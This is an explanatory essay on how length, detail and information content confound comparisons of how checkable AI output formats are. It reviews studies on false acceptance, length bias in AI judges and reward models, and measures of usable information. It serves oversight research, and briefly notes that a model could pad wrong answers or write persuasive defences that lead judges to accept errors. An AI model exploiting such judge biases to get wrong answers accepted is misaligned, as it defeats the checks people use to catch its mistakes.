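# Length, detail and information content as confounds when comparing how checkable AI output formats are

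## What is compared, and why longer or fuller outputs confuse the comparison

The checkability of an AI output is how reliably a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, accepts it when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. AI safety researchers study checkability because people increasingly rely on AI answers they could not have worked out themselves, and because developers need a way to catch mistakes made by systems more capable than their overseers. One way to help the judge is to change the output's format, which includes its structure, wording, length and interface. Researchers compare the checkability of formats such as paragraphs of reasoning, tables, graphs, quoted passages from a source, and debates between two AI systems in front of the judge.

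Formats seldom differ in only one respect, though. A table may hold more evidence than the paragraph it replaces. A debate contains arguments from two speakers, while a plain explanation has only one. Judges may also spend longer on one format than on another. When accuracy rises after a change of format, the cause may be the new structure, or it may be the extra words, evidence or time. Length, detail and information content are confounds when they vary along with the structure, because they could also explain the result.

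### The basic experiment

The basic experiment uses questions with known answers and a set of AI answers to them, some of which are wrong. The researcher shows the AI answers to judges in one of several formats, and each judge accepts or rejects every answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares five formats, using questions from a demanding entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The 125 judges were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow a solution but rarely enough to find one. Each judge saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the raw text it generates before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, a fourth saw a defense of the answer written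 afterwards by another model, and a fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

Judges who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time, little better than chance. The reasoning trace and the for-and-against explanation each raised accuracy to 60.4%, so the two formats are equally checkable by that measure.

### Why accuracy alone can mislead

Palod and colleagues also counted acceptances of correct and incorrect answers separately. Judges who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of the correct answers and 54.0% of the incorrect ones. Judges who saw the for-and-against explanation accepted 67.7% of the correct answers and 46.9% of the incorrect ones. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect answers that a judge accepts, therefore differed by 7 points between formats with identical accuracy. Judges who read the trace were more willing to accept any answer.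 Because half of the answers were correct, their extra mistakes on incorrect answers cancelled out their gains on correct ones.

Palod and colleagues' results suggest that the trace and the for-and-against explanation helped judges tell right from wrong about equally. This differs from the paper's conclusion that only the for-and-against explanation helped and that the trace merely persuaded. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers roughly measures how well judges separate the two, whatever their general willingness to accept. That gap was 21.0 points with the trace, 20.8 with the for-and-against explanation and 6.2 with the bare answer. The two explanation formats differed in how readily judges accepted answers, but even that difference is uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a 7-point difference in false acceptance is about the size of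 its own standard error.

The theory of interactive proofs splits reliability in a similar way, into completeness and soundness, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) borrowed both terms in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Completeness means that a helpful AI system produces correct solutions and the judge accepts them. Soundness means that the judge rejects every incorrect solution, even from the same kind of system trained to mislead. No person or neural network meets either standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues, who also tested human judges under time limits, settled for judges that accept most correct solutions and few incorrect ones.

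Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, amended the 2024 definition of completeness. Under the 2024 definition, a system that gets many questions wrong fails completeness even if a judge can check its answers perfectly. Kim and Lee apply completeness only where the system's answer is correct, which separates checkability from the system's accuracy. Format comparisons need the same separation, which researchers get by showing every group of judges the same share of wrong answers.

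The size of that share matters too. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, a judge who accepts correct answers at rate *a* and incorrect ones at rate *f* has an overall accuracy of

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

If a proportion *p* of the answers is correct, a judge who accepts every answer without reading it scores *p*, or 70% when 70% of the answers are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing AI judges by the average of their acceptance rate on correct answers and their rejection rate on incorrect ones, which does not depend on *p*.

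*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO, shows how much this can matter. In the study, 162 participants checked 15 AI answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search algorithm had picked, and the third saw an AI model's explanation of the answer.

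| What the judge could consult | Accuracy | Share of all answers accepted | Implied false acceptance rate | Time per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | 45.8 s |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | 33.0 s |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | 25.4 s |

The implied rates are calculated from accuracy and overall acceptance, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but the differences in catching errors were large and significant, and judges who saw the AI explanation caught far fewer. If half of the answers had been wrong and judges had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the three groups' accuracy would have been about 82%, 82% and 69%.

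AI judges lean towards acceptance as well. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in models used as judges, which accept most correct outputs but reject few incorrect ones. Material unrelated to the answer under review can raise acceptance further. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge whose prompt contained mostly accepted examples accepted 86.0% and 83.0% of the answers in two datasets, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. Mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect in the other direction. A longer or better-presented answer might also raise acceptance, and a researcher who reports only accuracy could miss the effect.

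### Four properties that change together

In the CSIRO study, one group judged answers using the full article, which was long, held every relevant fact and took the most time to use. A second group had retrieved paragraphs, which were shorter but could leave out a fact the judge needed. The third had an AI explanation, which was the quickest to use and, unlike the article and the paragraphs, included a verdict on whether the answer was correct.

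This section distinguishes structure, length, content units and judge effort. Structure is how given content is arranged, whether as prose, numbered steps, a table, a graph or opposing speeches. Length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A content unit is one separately checkable claim, calculation or piece of evidence. Judge effort is the time and attention the judge spends on checking. Researchers usually measure it by response time. For example, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports response time and accuracy for text, code-like and graph explanations.

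In most real comparisons, several of the four change at once, but any of them can change alone. A writer can double an answer's length with padding that gives the judge nothing new to check, or turn a paragraph into a table in almost the same words. A judge can spend ten seconds or two minutes on the same page.

Suppose that a model answers a set of questions in two formats. Its prose answers run to 120 words with 2 pieces of evidence, and judges using them reach 70% accuracy. Its tables run to 260 words with 5 pieces of evidence, and judges reach 80%. The 10-point difference could have several causes. The rows and columns may be easier to scan. The three extra pieces of evidence give judges three more places to catch an error. The longer answers may also look more thorough, and they probably held the judges' attention for longer. The word counts do not help to separate these explanations,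 because length and evidence rise almost in proportion, with one piece of evidence for every 60 words of prose and one for every 52 words of table.

### Total effect and effect at fixed content

Write Y(*s*, *c*) for the average accuracy of judges who see content *c* in structure *s*. (The false acceptance rate could take the place of accuracy, and often should.) The experiment measured two values of Y, and their difference is the total effect of the format, the change in judge performance when one format replaces another with all that comes with it:

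Y(table, 5 pieces) − Y(prose, 2 pieces) = 80 − 70 = 10 points.

The effect at fixed content is the change when the structure changes and the content units stay the same:

Y(table, 5 pieces) − Y(prose, 5 pieces).

Nobody measured the second term of this difference. Adding it to the total and subtracting it again shows what is missing:

10 points = [Y(table, 5) − Y(prose, 5)] + [Y(prose, 5) − Y(prose, 2)].

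The first bracket is the effect of using a table instead of prose when there are five pieces of evidence. The second is the effect of adding three pieces of evidence in prose. The experiment measures only their sum, so the table could account for all of the gain or none of it. The table could even make judges worse, if the added evidence helps them more than the table hurts. A researcher could also compare the two structures at two pieces of evidence, which would require the other missing value, Y(table, 2). The answer might differ, since a table could help only when there is enough evidence for judges to lose track of it. A crossed design, covered in a later section, measures all four combinations.

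Assigning judges to formats at random does not solve this problem. It makes the groups of judges alike, so the 10 points are a fair estimate of the total effect, but the outputs can still differ in length and detail.

Researchers who study how texts affect readers have faced the same problem. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes an attribute's isolated effect from its natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. For example, optimistic texts also tend to express positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism is partly an effect of emotion. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) makes a similar distinction between changing only one attribute of a text and assigning a label that may change others too. "Table" in the invented example is such a label, because it stands for a combination of structure, length and evidence.

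Which effect to estimate depends on how the answer will be used. A developer who must deploy one of these two outputs may want the total effect, because users will see the whole table, with 260 words and 5 pieces of evidence. The developer can then weigh the 10 points against the extra reading time. A researcher who asks why the table works needs the effect at fixed content. So does a developer who wants to know whether adding three pieces of evidence to the existing prose would work as well, or who plans to put quite different material into tables.

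### Length as confounder and as mediator

Extra length can be either a confounder or a mediator in a comparison of formats. It is a confounder when something other than the structure makes one format longer. For example, the researcher's prompts might have asked for "a detailed table" and "a short explanation", in which case the request for detail made the table longer. Length is a mediator when the structure itself produces it and it then affects the judge. A debate tends to run longer than one speaker's argument because each speaker has to state a case and answer the other side. Removing that extra length would also remove part of how the format works.

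A researcher can check whether a competent writer could produce the structure at the other format's length without dropping any content units. If so, the researcher can remove the extra length. If the structure needs the extra length, an experiment at equal length answers a different question from the one a developer faces.

Sometimes even a close look at the outputs does not show whether better structure or shorter length made them easier to check. Kim and Lee trained a "translator" model to rewrite fixed solutions to school mathematics problems so that a small AI judge could check them. As training went on, the rewritten solutions generally became both more structured and shorter. They may have become shorter because they were better structured, or training may have favoured structure and brevity separately.

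Adding length to the notation makes the choice explicit. Let L(*s*, *c*) be the number of words that structure *s* takes to display content *c*. The effect at fixed content lets length follow structure:

Y(table, *c*, L(table, *c*)) − Y(prose, *c*, L(prose, *c*)).

A stricter comparison also holds length at some chosen value *l*:

Y(table, *c*, *l*) − Y(prose, *c*, *l*).

Statisticians call the effect at fixed content a controlled direct effect, the effect of a treatment when the mediator (here, content) has the same value for everyone. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) showed in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that experimenters can identify such effects by giving or withholding information about the mediator.

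*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts the results of a benchmark in which an AI model picks the better of two responses. It treats length as an unwanted mediator and estimates what the result would be if length had no effect. This works for ranking models, since a model should not win by being wordy, but it is less suitable for comparing checkability because the added words may include the step where a judge would find the error.

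### Equal information, unequal search

Structure can affect how easily readers draw inferences, even when the content is the same. In their classic paper *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer from each everything that is in the other. The two are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A diagram and a list of sentences can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent. Siau (2004), in *Informational and computational equivalence in comparing information modeling methods*, later proposed using both criteria to compare methods for modeling information systems.

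Larkin and Simon's simpler example is a mechanics problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, in which the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. They wrote the problem as a list of formal statements, then indexed the same statements by location, as a diagram does. Both versions take the same seven steps to solve and give a ratio of 5 to 1. With the list, the solver has to search the statements at each step for the relevant ones, and Larkin and Simon counted 138 elements searched in total. With the diagram, each step ends next to the information needed for the next one, so the solver hardly has to search. These counts come from a model solver with a simple rule for moving its attention, so they show how a diagram can reduce search but don't measure how much diagrams help people.

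A second example, from geometry, shows why content units are hard to count. A written problem mentions two parallel lines and two lines that cross them, and asks for a proof that the resulting triangles are congruent. It does not list the angles and segments that the proof requires, so a solver has to construct them from the sentences. In a drawing, the solver sees them at once. The sentences imply everything the drawing shows, so a researcher who counts everything a reader could infer will find the same amount of content in both. If the researcher counts only displayed facts, the drawing has more. Anyone who plans a matched-content design, an experiment that shows the same content units in different structures, has to choose between these ways of counting.

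Larkin and Simon conclude that the advantages of diagrams are computational and that diagrams help only those who know how to use them. Physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from a diagram find it largely useless. Similarly, Serbian and Croatian are almost the same language written in different alphabets, but a reader used to one alphabet struggles with a newspaper in the other. Even with content fixed, the effect depends on the judge as well as the structure. A graph that helps an engineer work faster may do little for a layperson, and an AI judge that receives the graph as a string of text may lose the benefit of having everything in one place.

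### What judges infer from a format

Judges also infer things that an output does not contain. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) analysed this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Political scientists often change one detail of an imaginary scenario and attribute the change in people's responses to that detail. This inference is sound only if the versions are information equivalent, meaning that the change does not alter any respondent's beliefs about the background of the scenario. Random assignment does not guarantee information equivalence.

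The main experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, with 3,080 American respondents, described a country close to building a nuclear weapon and called it either a democracy or not a democracy. Respondents said whether they would support an attack and answered questions about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues call these questions placebo tests, because the answers should stay the same if the label changes only whether respondents think the country is a democracy. In the basic version of the scenario, the label shifted average beliefs about all ten features. Lower support for attacking a democracy could therefore have come from a belief that the country was rich, European or an ally.

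Dafoe and colleagues then tried to repair the design. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the imbalance on those features and closely related ones, but left large imbalances on the others. Adding a chance event to the story worked better. In one version, the president survives an assassination attempt and democracy continues; in the other, the president dies and the army takes over. All three designs still gave the same qualitative result, that people are less willing to attack a democracy, so a conclusion may be true even if a lack of information equivalence makes it unreliable.

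A format can influence judges much as the word "democracy" influenced these respondents. Someone who sees a neat table with sources may suppose that a more capable model wrote it, or that a person has already checked it. The CSIRO study contains a hint of this. All three groups judged answers from the same pool, but those who read an AI explanation rated their trust in the AI behind the answers at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who read the full article and 4.3 for those who read the retrieved paragraphs. Judges gave these ratings after the task, so, as Irons and colleagues note, they may have trusted the system more because they had accepted more of its answers.

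Placebo tests are easy to use in format experiments. A researcher can ask judges how capable they think the model is, or how much of the source they think it consulted, and see whether the answers differ between formats with the same content. The researcher can also tell every group these facts outright. Dafoe and colleagues warn that doing so controls for little beyond the facts stated, that a badly chosen control can increase the bias, and that a long list of controls leads to scenarios respondents find implausible. Format experiments quickly run into this last problem, because equalising length could mean cutting a debate to 120 words or padding a two-item table to 260, and no developer would deploy either output.

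## How length alone changes judges' confidence and verdicts

Longer explanations can make people more confident in an AI answer without helping them tell whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which remains one of the few experiments to vary the length of AI explanations and measure both confidence and discrimination between right and wrong answers.

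### An experiment with three lengths

The experiment had 179 participants in three groups. Two groups of 60 saw multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 to exam questions in subjects such as physics and history. The third group, of 59, saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. Each participant saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Between 50% and 63% of the answers in the three question pools were correct.

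Steyvers and colleagues tested nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. They gave the model no instruction about length for the long explanations and told it to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest explanations gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Each participant saw a question only once, but the explanation varied between participants, so all nine kinds covered roughly the same questions.

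Participants were more confident when the model sounded more certain and when it wrote more. The Bayes factor for long over short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if the two affect confidence differently as if they do not. For short explanations over the bare statement, it was above 100. These figures measure how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is.

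Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties usually counted as half. Random ratings give an AUC of 0.5, and rating every correct answer above every incorrect one gives 1. The mean AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement of certainty. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if the two do not differ as if they do. For GPT-3.5, participants read about a hundred more words with the long explanations and were no better at spotting the wrong answers.

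Both scores are close to chance, partly because most participants knew little about the subjects. The design also lowered the scores, because the model expressed high or low certainty regardless of whether its answer was right, which pushed ratings up and down at random. In a companion experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The result is therefore good evidence about judges who can hardly check an answer. Judges with more knowledge might have found errors in the longer text.

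### Why this is a shift in acceptance

AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it stays the same if a judge becomes equally more confident in every answer. Suppose a judge rates two correct answers at 75 and 55, and two incorrect ones at 65 and 45. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations add 20 points to every rating, the AUC is still 0.75. But if the judge accepts every answer rated above 60, the judge accepts one correct and one incorrect answer before the increase, and all four answers after it. Accuracy stays at 50%, while the false acceptance rate doubles from 50% to 100%.

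Inferring acceptance from confidence assumes that the judge keeps the same cut-off. The participants gave probabilities and did not accept or reject answers. They also saw all three lengths mixed together, which made the differences easy to notice. In many format comparisons, each judge sees only one format. A judge who reads only long explanations may get used to them and demand more before accepting an answer, which would reduce the effect of length.

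### Longer explanations also gave more reasons

Even this experiment changed the explanations' content along with their length. One question described a moving cart that hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and asked what the two carts have in common afterwards. The answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. The long version cited the conservation of momentum instead, and added that the carts' kinetic energies and momenta would differ because their masses do. It contained more content units than the short version, and one of them ruled out two of the other options. A short explanation written to sound unsure ended by naming a different answer. The higher confidence in long explanations could therefore come from the number of words, the added reasons or both.

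In a cleaner test, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) took ten reviews of academic papers and made a "uselessly elongated" version of each, adding words but no content. Evaluators were randomly assigned to score one version or the other, and they rated the longer reviews more highly. This suggests that padding alone can improve how people rate a text. But the evaluators were scoring the quality of a review, not deciding whether an answer was correct. An equivalent test of checkability would pad the explanations of both correct and incorrect answers and count how many of each the judges accept.

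### Measuring length bias in AI judges

Researchers who study AI judges usually show them two responses and ask which is better. Length bias is then the difference between two accuracies:

length bias = accuracy when the better response is longer − accuracy when the better response is shorter.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measured length bias in AI judges that compare answers to questions about images. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100 points, and one that ignores length should score about zero, however often it is wrong. The bias ranged from 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 32.9 for GPT-4o. The study counted the answer people preferred as the better one. The judges' stronger preference for informative answers remained after Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths.

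People show a similar bias when they compare responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of speech models, reports a length bias of 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for AI judges.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' responses during training, on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, so one solution in each pair was objectively correct. A language model had rewritten some solutions to be at least two to three times as long.

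| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution was concise | Accuracy when the correct solution was verbose | Length bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Four of the five models did better when the correct solution was the concise one. They may have learned to rate wordy solutions lower. But the instruction for the rewrites was to add explanation and context as well as words, so a wrong solution may also have become easier to catch once every step was spelled out.

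Two other studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about some of the same judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict. The study's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used 2,391 pairs of ordinary responses from MT-Bench, a common test of AI judges, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict.

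| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation on ordinary pairs (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

All 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had correlations below 0.011. They conclude that length bias no longer needs to be a main concern in standard comparisons of two responses. They note that they used only one set of instructions and switched off reasoning in models that normally use it.

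The two sets of results may be compatible. Ordinary responses differ in quality, and a mild preference for length will seldom outweigh a clear difference, but it can decide the verdict when two responses differ only in padding. Soumik's control pairs fit this account. When he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges, including the two that had not favoured padding, preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

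A judge checking answers near the limit of their ability is probably closer to the situation in Soumik's padded pairs, because they cannot see the difference in quality that should decide their verdict. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak reassurance for format experiments. But Soumik's figures are limited too. With 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 means it preferred the shorter response only six more times than the longer one, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the padding.

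Length can also affect a judge's accuracy, apart from any preference for longer or shorter text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) grouped outputs by length and measured the accuracy of four recent AI judges in each group. Accuracy generally fell as length increased in three of the six datasets. In another it peaked among fairly short outputs, and in one some judges did better on longer outputs. Longer outputs may answer harder questions, so these trends do not isolate the effect of length.

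### Two kinds of imbalance

Length can distort a format comparison in two ways. One format may be longer than another, as the tables were in the earlier example, or the correct answers within a format may be longer or shorter than the wrong ones.

These imbalances have different effects on a judge who favours long answers. If all the tables are long, the judge becomes more willing to accept both correct and incorrect ones, so the false acceptance rate rises but the AUC need not change. If only the correct tables are long, the judge rates them above the incorrect ones without checking anything, and the AUC rises. Reporting the AUC therefore helps when length differs between formats, but not when it differs between correct and incorrect answers.

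The reward models above show how large the second problem can be. If the correct solution is the longer one in a share *q* of pairs, a model's overall accuracy is

*q* × (accuracy when the correct solution is verbose) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy when it is concise).

With *q* at 90%, DeBERTa would score 80.3% and AllenAI-Llama-8B 58.7%. With *q* at 10%, they would score 52.9% and 78.7%, reversing their ranking even though neither model has changed. Similarly, two equally checkable formats could appear to differ by more than 20 points if correct answers tend to be longer in one and shorter in the other.

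Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this imbalance in *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions that had at least one correct and one incorrect response. Because one model wrote both responses in a pair, they tend to be similar in style and length. The correct responses average 562.29 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.16.

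Responses within a pair can differ in length even when the averages are equal. A wrong response could be 300 tokens longer in one pair and 300 shorter in the next. A judge biased towards longer responses would still make extra mistakes on the first pair, but it could gain little overall by always choosing the longer response. When Tan and colleagues first tested GPT-4o as a judge, it scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, about what guessing would achieve. In 2026, Norman and colleagues reported 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Norman and colleagues scored more leniently, since Tan and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if it changed when the two responses swapped places. Even so, the newer judges can evidently find errors without help from a difference in average length.

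Researchers can also create length imbalances on purpose. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct reasoning with short incorrect reasoning, and short correct with long incorrect. In its hardest cases, the correct response is a bare final answer and the incorrect one is a full chain of reasoning from a strong model. Comparing a judge's accuracy on each type of pair shows how much it relies on length, which an average over a balanced set of pairs would hide.

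A format can make correct answers longer than wrong ones. If it requires quoted evidence, for example, a model may find several passages to support a correct answer and only one for a wrong answer. Length is then a mediator of the format's effect and a useful clue to correctness, at least until a model learns to pad its wrong answers.

### Length as a cue to quality

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that their participants read the explanations superficially and used length as a sign of accuracy. The idea comes from research on persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. They argue that people who think carefully about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while people who are unmotivated or unable to do so rely on surface cues. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, these cues include the speaker's apparent expertise and the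 number of arguments.

*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes a 1984 study by Petty and Cacioppo in which readers who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with messages containing nine arguments than with messages containing three. An advertising experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, supports the wider account. The strength of an advertisement's arguments mattered more to students who had a reason to care about the product, while the fame of its endorsers mattered more to students who did not.

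The account fits Steyvers and colleagues' participants fairly well. They received a fixed payment of $5 or $8, and few had the knowledge to check the answers. When participants in the multiple-choice groups rejected the model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. But the experiment did not vary how carefully they read, and someone could read a long explanation closely and still be convinced because they lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong. To separate superficial reading from lack of knowledge, a researcher could vary both length and payment for correct verdicts. Payment would give judges more reason to read closely, so it should shrink the effect of length if they use length as a shortcut, but make little difference if they simply lack knowledge.

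Petty and Cacioppo measured agreement with an opinion, so their readers, unlike people checking an output, had no correct verdict to reach. Nine arguments also contain more content than three, so the 1984 result concerns the amount of argument as much as the number of words. The peer-review trial kept content the same, so it is closer to a test of length as a cue.

The comparison with inattentive readers is only an analogy for AI judges, and their training offers a more direct explanation. Developers often train models on human choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which reward models learned to score longer responses higher even when the extra text did not make them more helpful. This can explain why a judge would favour longer responses, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 and four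 of the five reward models favoured shorter ones. Their developers may have trained them to avoid wordiness. Soumik advises researchers to test the judge they plan to use, since they can't assume the size or direction of its bias.

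## How extra evidence changes what a judge can check

Most longer formats also contain more content, which may help a judge catch an error or may make a wrong answer more convincing. The effect depends on what the added text contains and how the judge can use it.

### New facts, repetition and derived steps

Added text can state new facts, repeat what the output already contains, or spell out steps that follow from it.

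Adding a fact can make an uncheckable answer checkable. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question asking which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film that does not mention she is Swedish, so a judge who does not already know this cannot see that the answer is wrong.

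Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the missing fact. Their 95 participants each judged ten answers from a small language model, seven right and three wrong. One group saw only the paragraph that contained the answer, and another also saw the paragraph needed to check it. The second paragraph lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 61% to 47%, while acceptance of correct answers stayed at about 88%. It therefore helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply making them more sceptical. Judges who had everything they needed still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their mistaken verdicts than the first group, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, although this difference missed the study's threshold for significance.

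Another group saw useful paragraphs mixed with on-topic paragraphs that did not help check the answer. This is a good control for format experiments because it separates the effect of a useful fact from the effect of having more to read.

Repetition adds no facts, but it can help a judge who missed a point the first time. The trial with padded peer reviews suggests that it can also raise people's ratings. Whether something counts as repetition depends on where it comes from. When two newspapers print the same figure, the second adds evidence if their reporters checked it separately, but not if one paper copied the other.

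Derived steps are harder to classify. Every line of a mathematical proof follows from the axioms, so in a strict sense the proof adds no information to them. Yet many people can check a proof that they could never have found. A measure of information can explain this only if it accounts for what the judge can work out.

### Information that a limited judge can use

Claude Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted coded messages to illustrate the problem. By Shannon's measure, the coded messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because an unlimited observer could decode them. But they are almost useless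 to an observer without that computing power.

Xu and colleagues' alternative, V-information, counts only what a particular observer can use. V is the set of prediction methods available to that observer. Each method *f* looks at some input *X* and assigns a probability, *f*[*X*](*Y*), to the true value of *Y*. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available method:

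H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the minimum, over all *f* in V, of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*).

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing *X*:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | nothing) − H_V(*Y* | *X*).

In a format experiment, *Y* is whether the AI's answer is correct, *X* is the output the judge sees, and *V* is everything the judge could do in the time available.

Suppose that an AI system gives 93,869 as the product of 37, 43 and 59, and that half of its answers to such questions are wrong. Before seeing the answer, the judge gives each verdict a probability of 50%, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. The numbers settle whether the answer is correct, so the question and answer together contain the full bit of Shannon information about the verdict. But a judge with 15 seconds and no calculator might be right only 60% of the time. If the judge's stated confidence is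 also 60%, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits,

and the usable information is 0.03 bits. Now suppose that the output also shows the two steps, 37 × 43 = 1,591 and 1,591 × 59 = 93,869. The judge can check each one roughly and is right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and the usable information rises to 0.53 bits. The Shannon information is still 1 bit, because the steps follow from the question.

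In Xu and colleagues' terms, computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes this as making existing information more usable. In the theory Finzi, Qiu and colleagues present in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the order of the data can also matter, unlike in Shannon's theory. Their measure concerns what a model can learn from training data, so it does not apply directly to a judge reading one answer. But it supports the same general point, that the arrangement of fixed content can change how much a limited observer gets from it.

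The same facts can be easier to use in one format than in another. Larkin and Simon's pulley problem, for example, takes less searching as a diagram than as a list. Researchers should therefore not try to equalise usable information between formats. If a table helps because it makes the same facts easier to use, equalising usable information would remove the effect they want to measure. They can instead hold the displayed facts constant and treat usable information as an outcome.

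V-information also has a built-in optimism. It assumes that the observer uses the best method in V, and V must include the option of ignoring the input. Average V-information can therefore never be negative, whereas a real judge may be unable to ignore a persuasive but wrong explanation. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for single cases, which can be negative:

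log₂(probability of the true value with the input) − log₂(probability without it).

If a persuasive defence of a wrong answer lowers the probability a judge gives to the correct verdict from 50% to 20%, the value is −1.32 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate these quantities for AI models by training a model twice, once with the input and once without, and comparing the two versions' probabilities on new cases.

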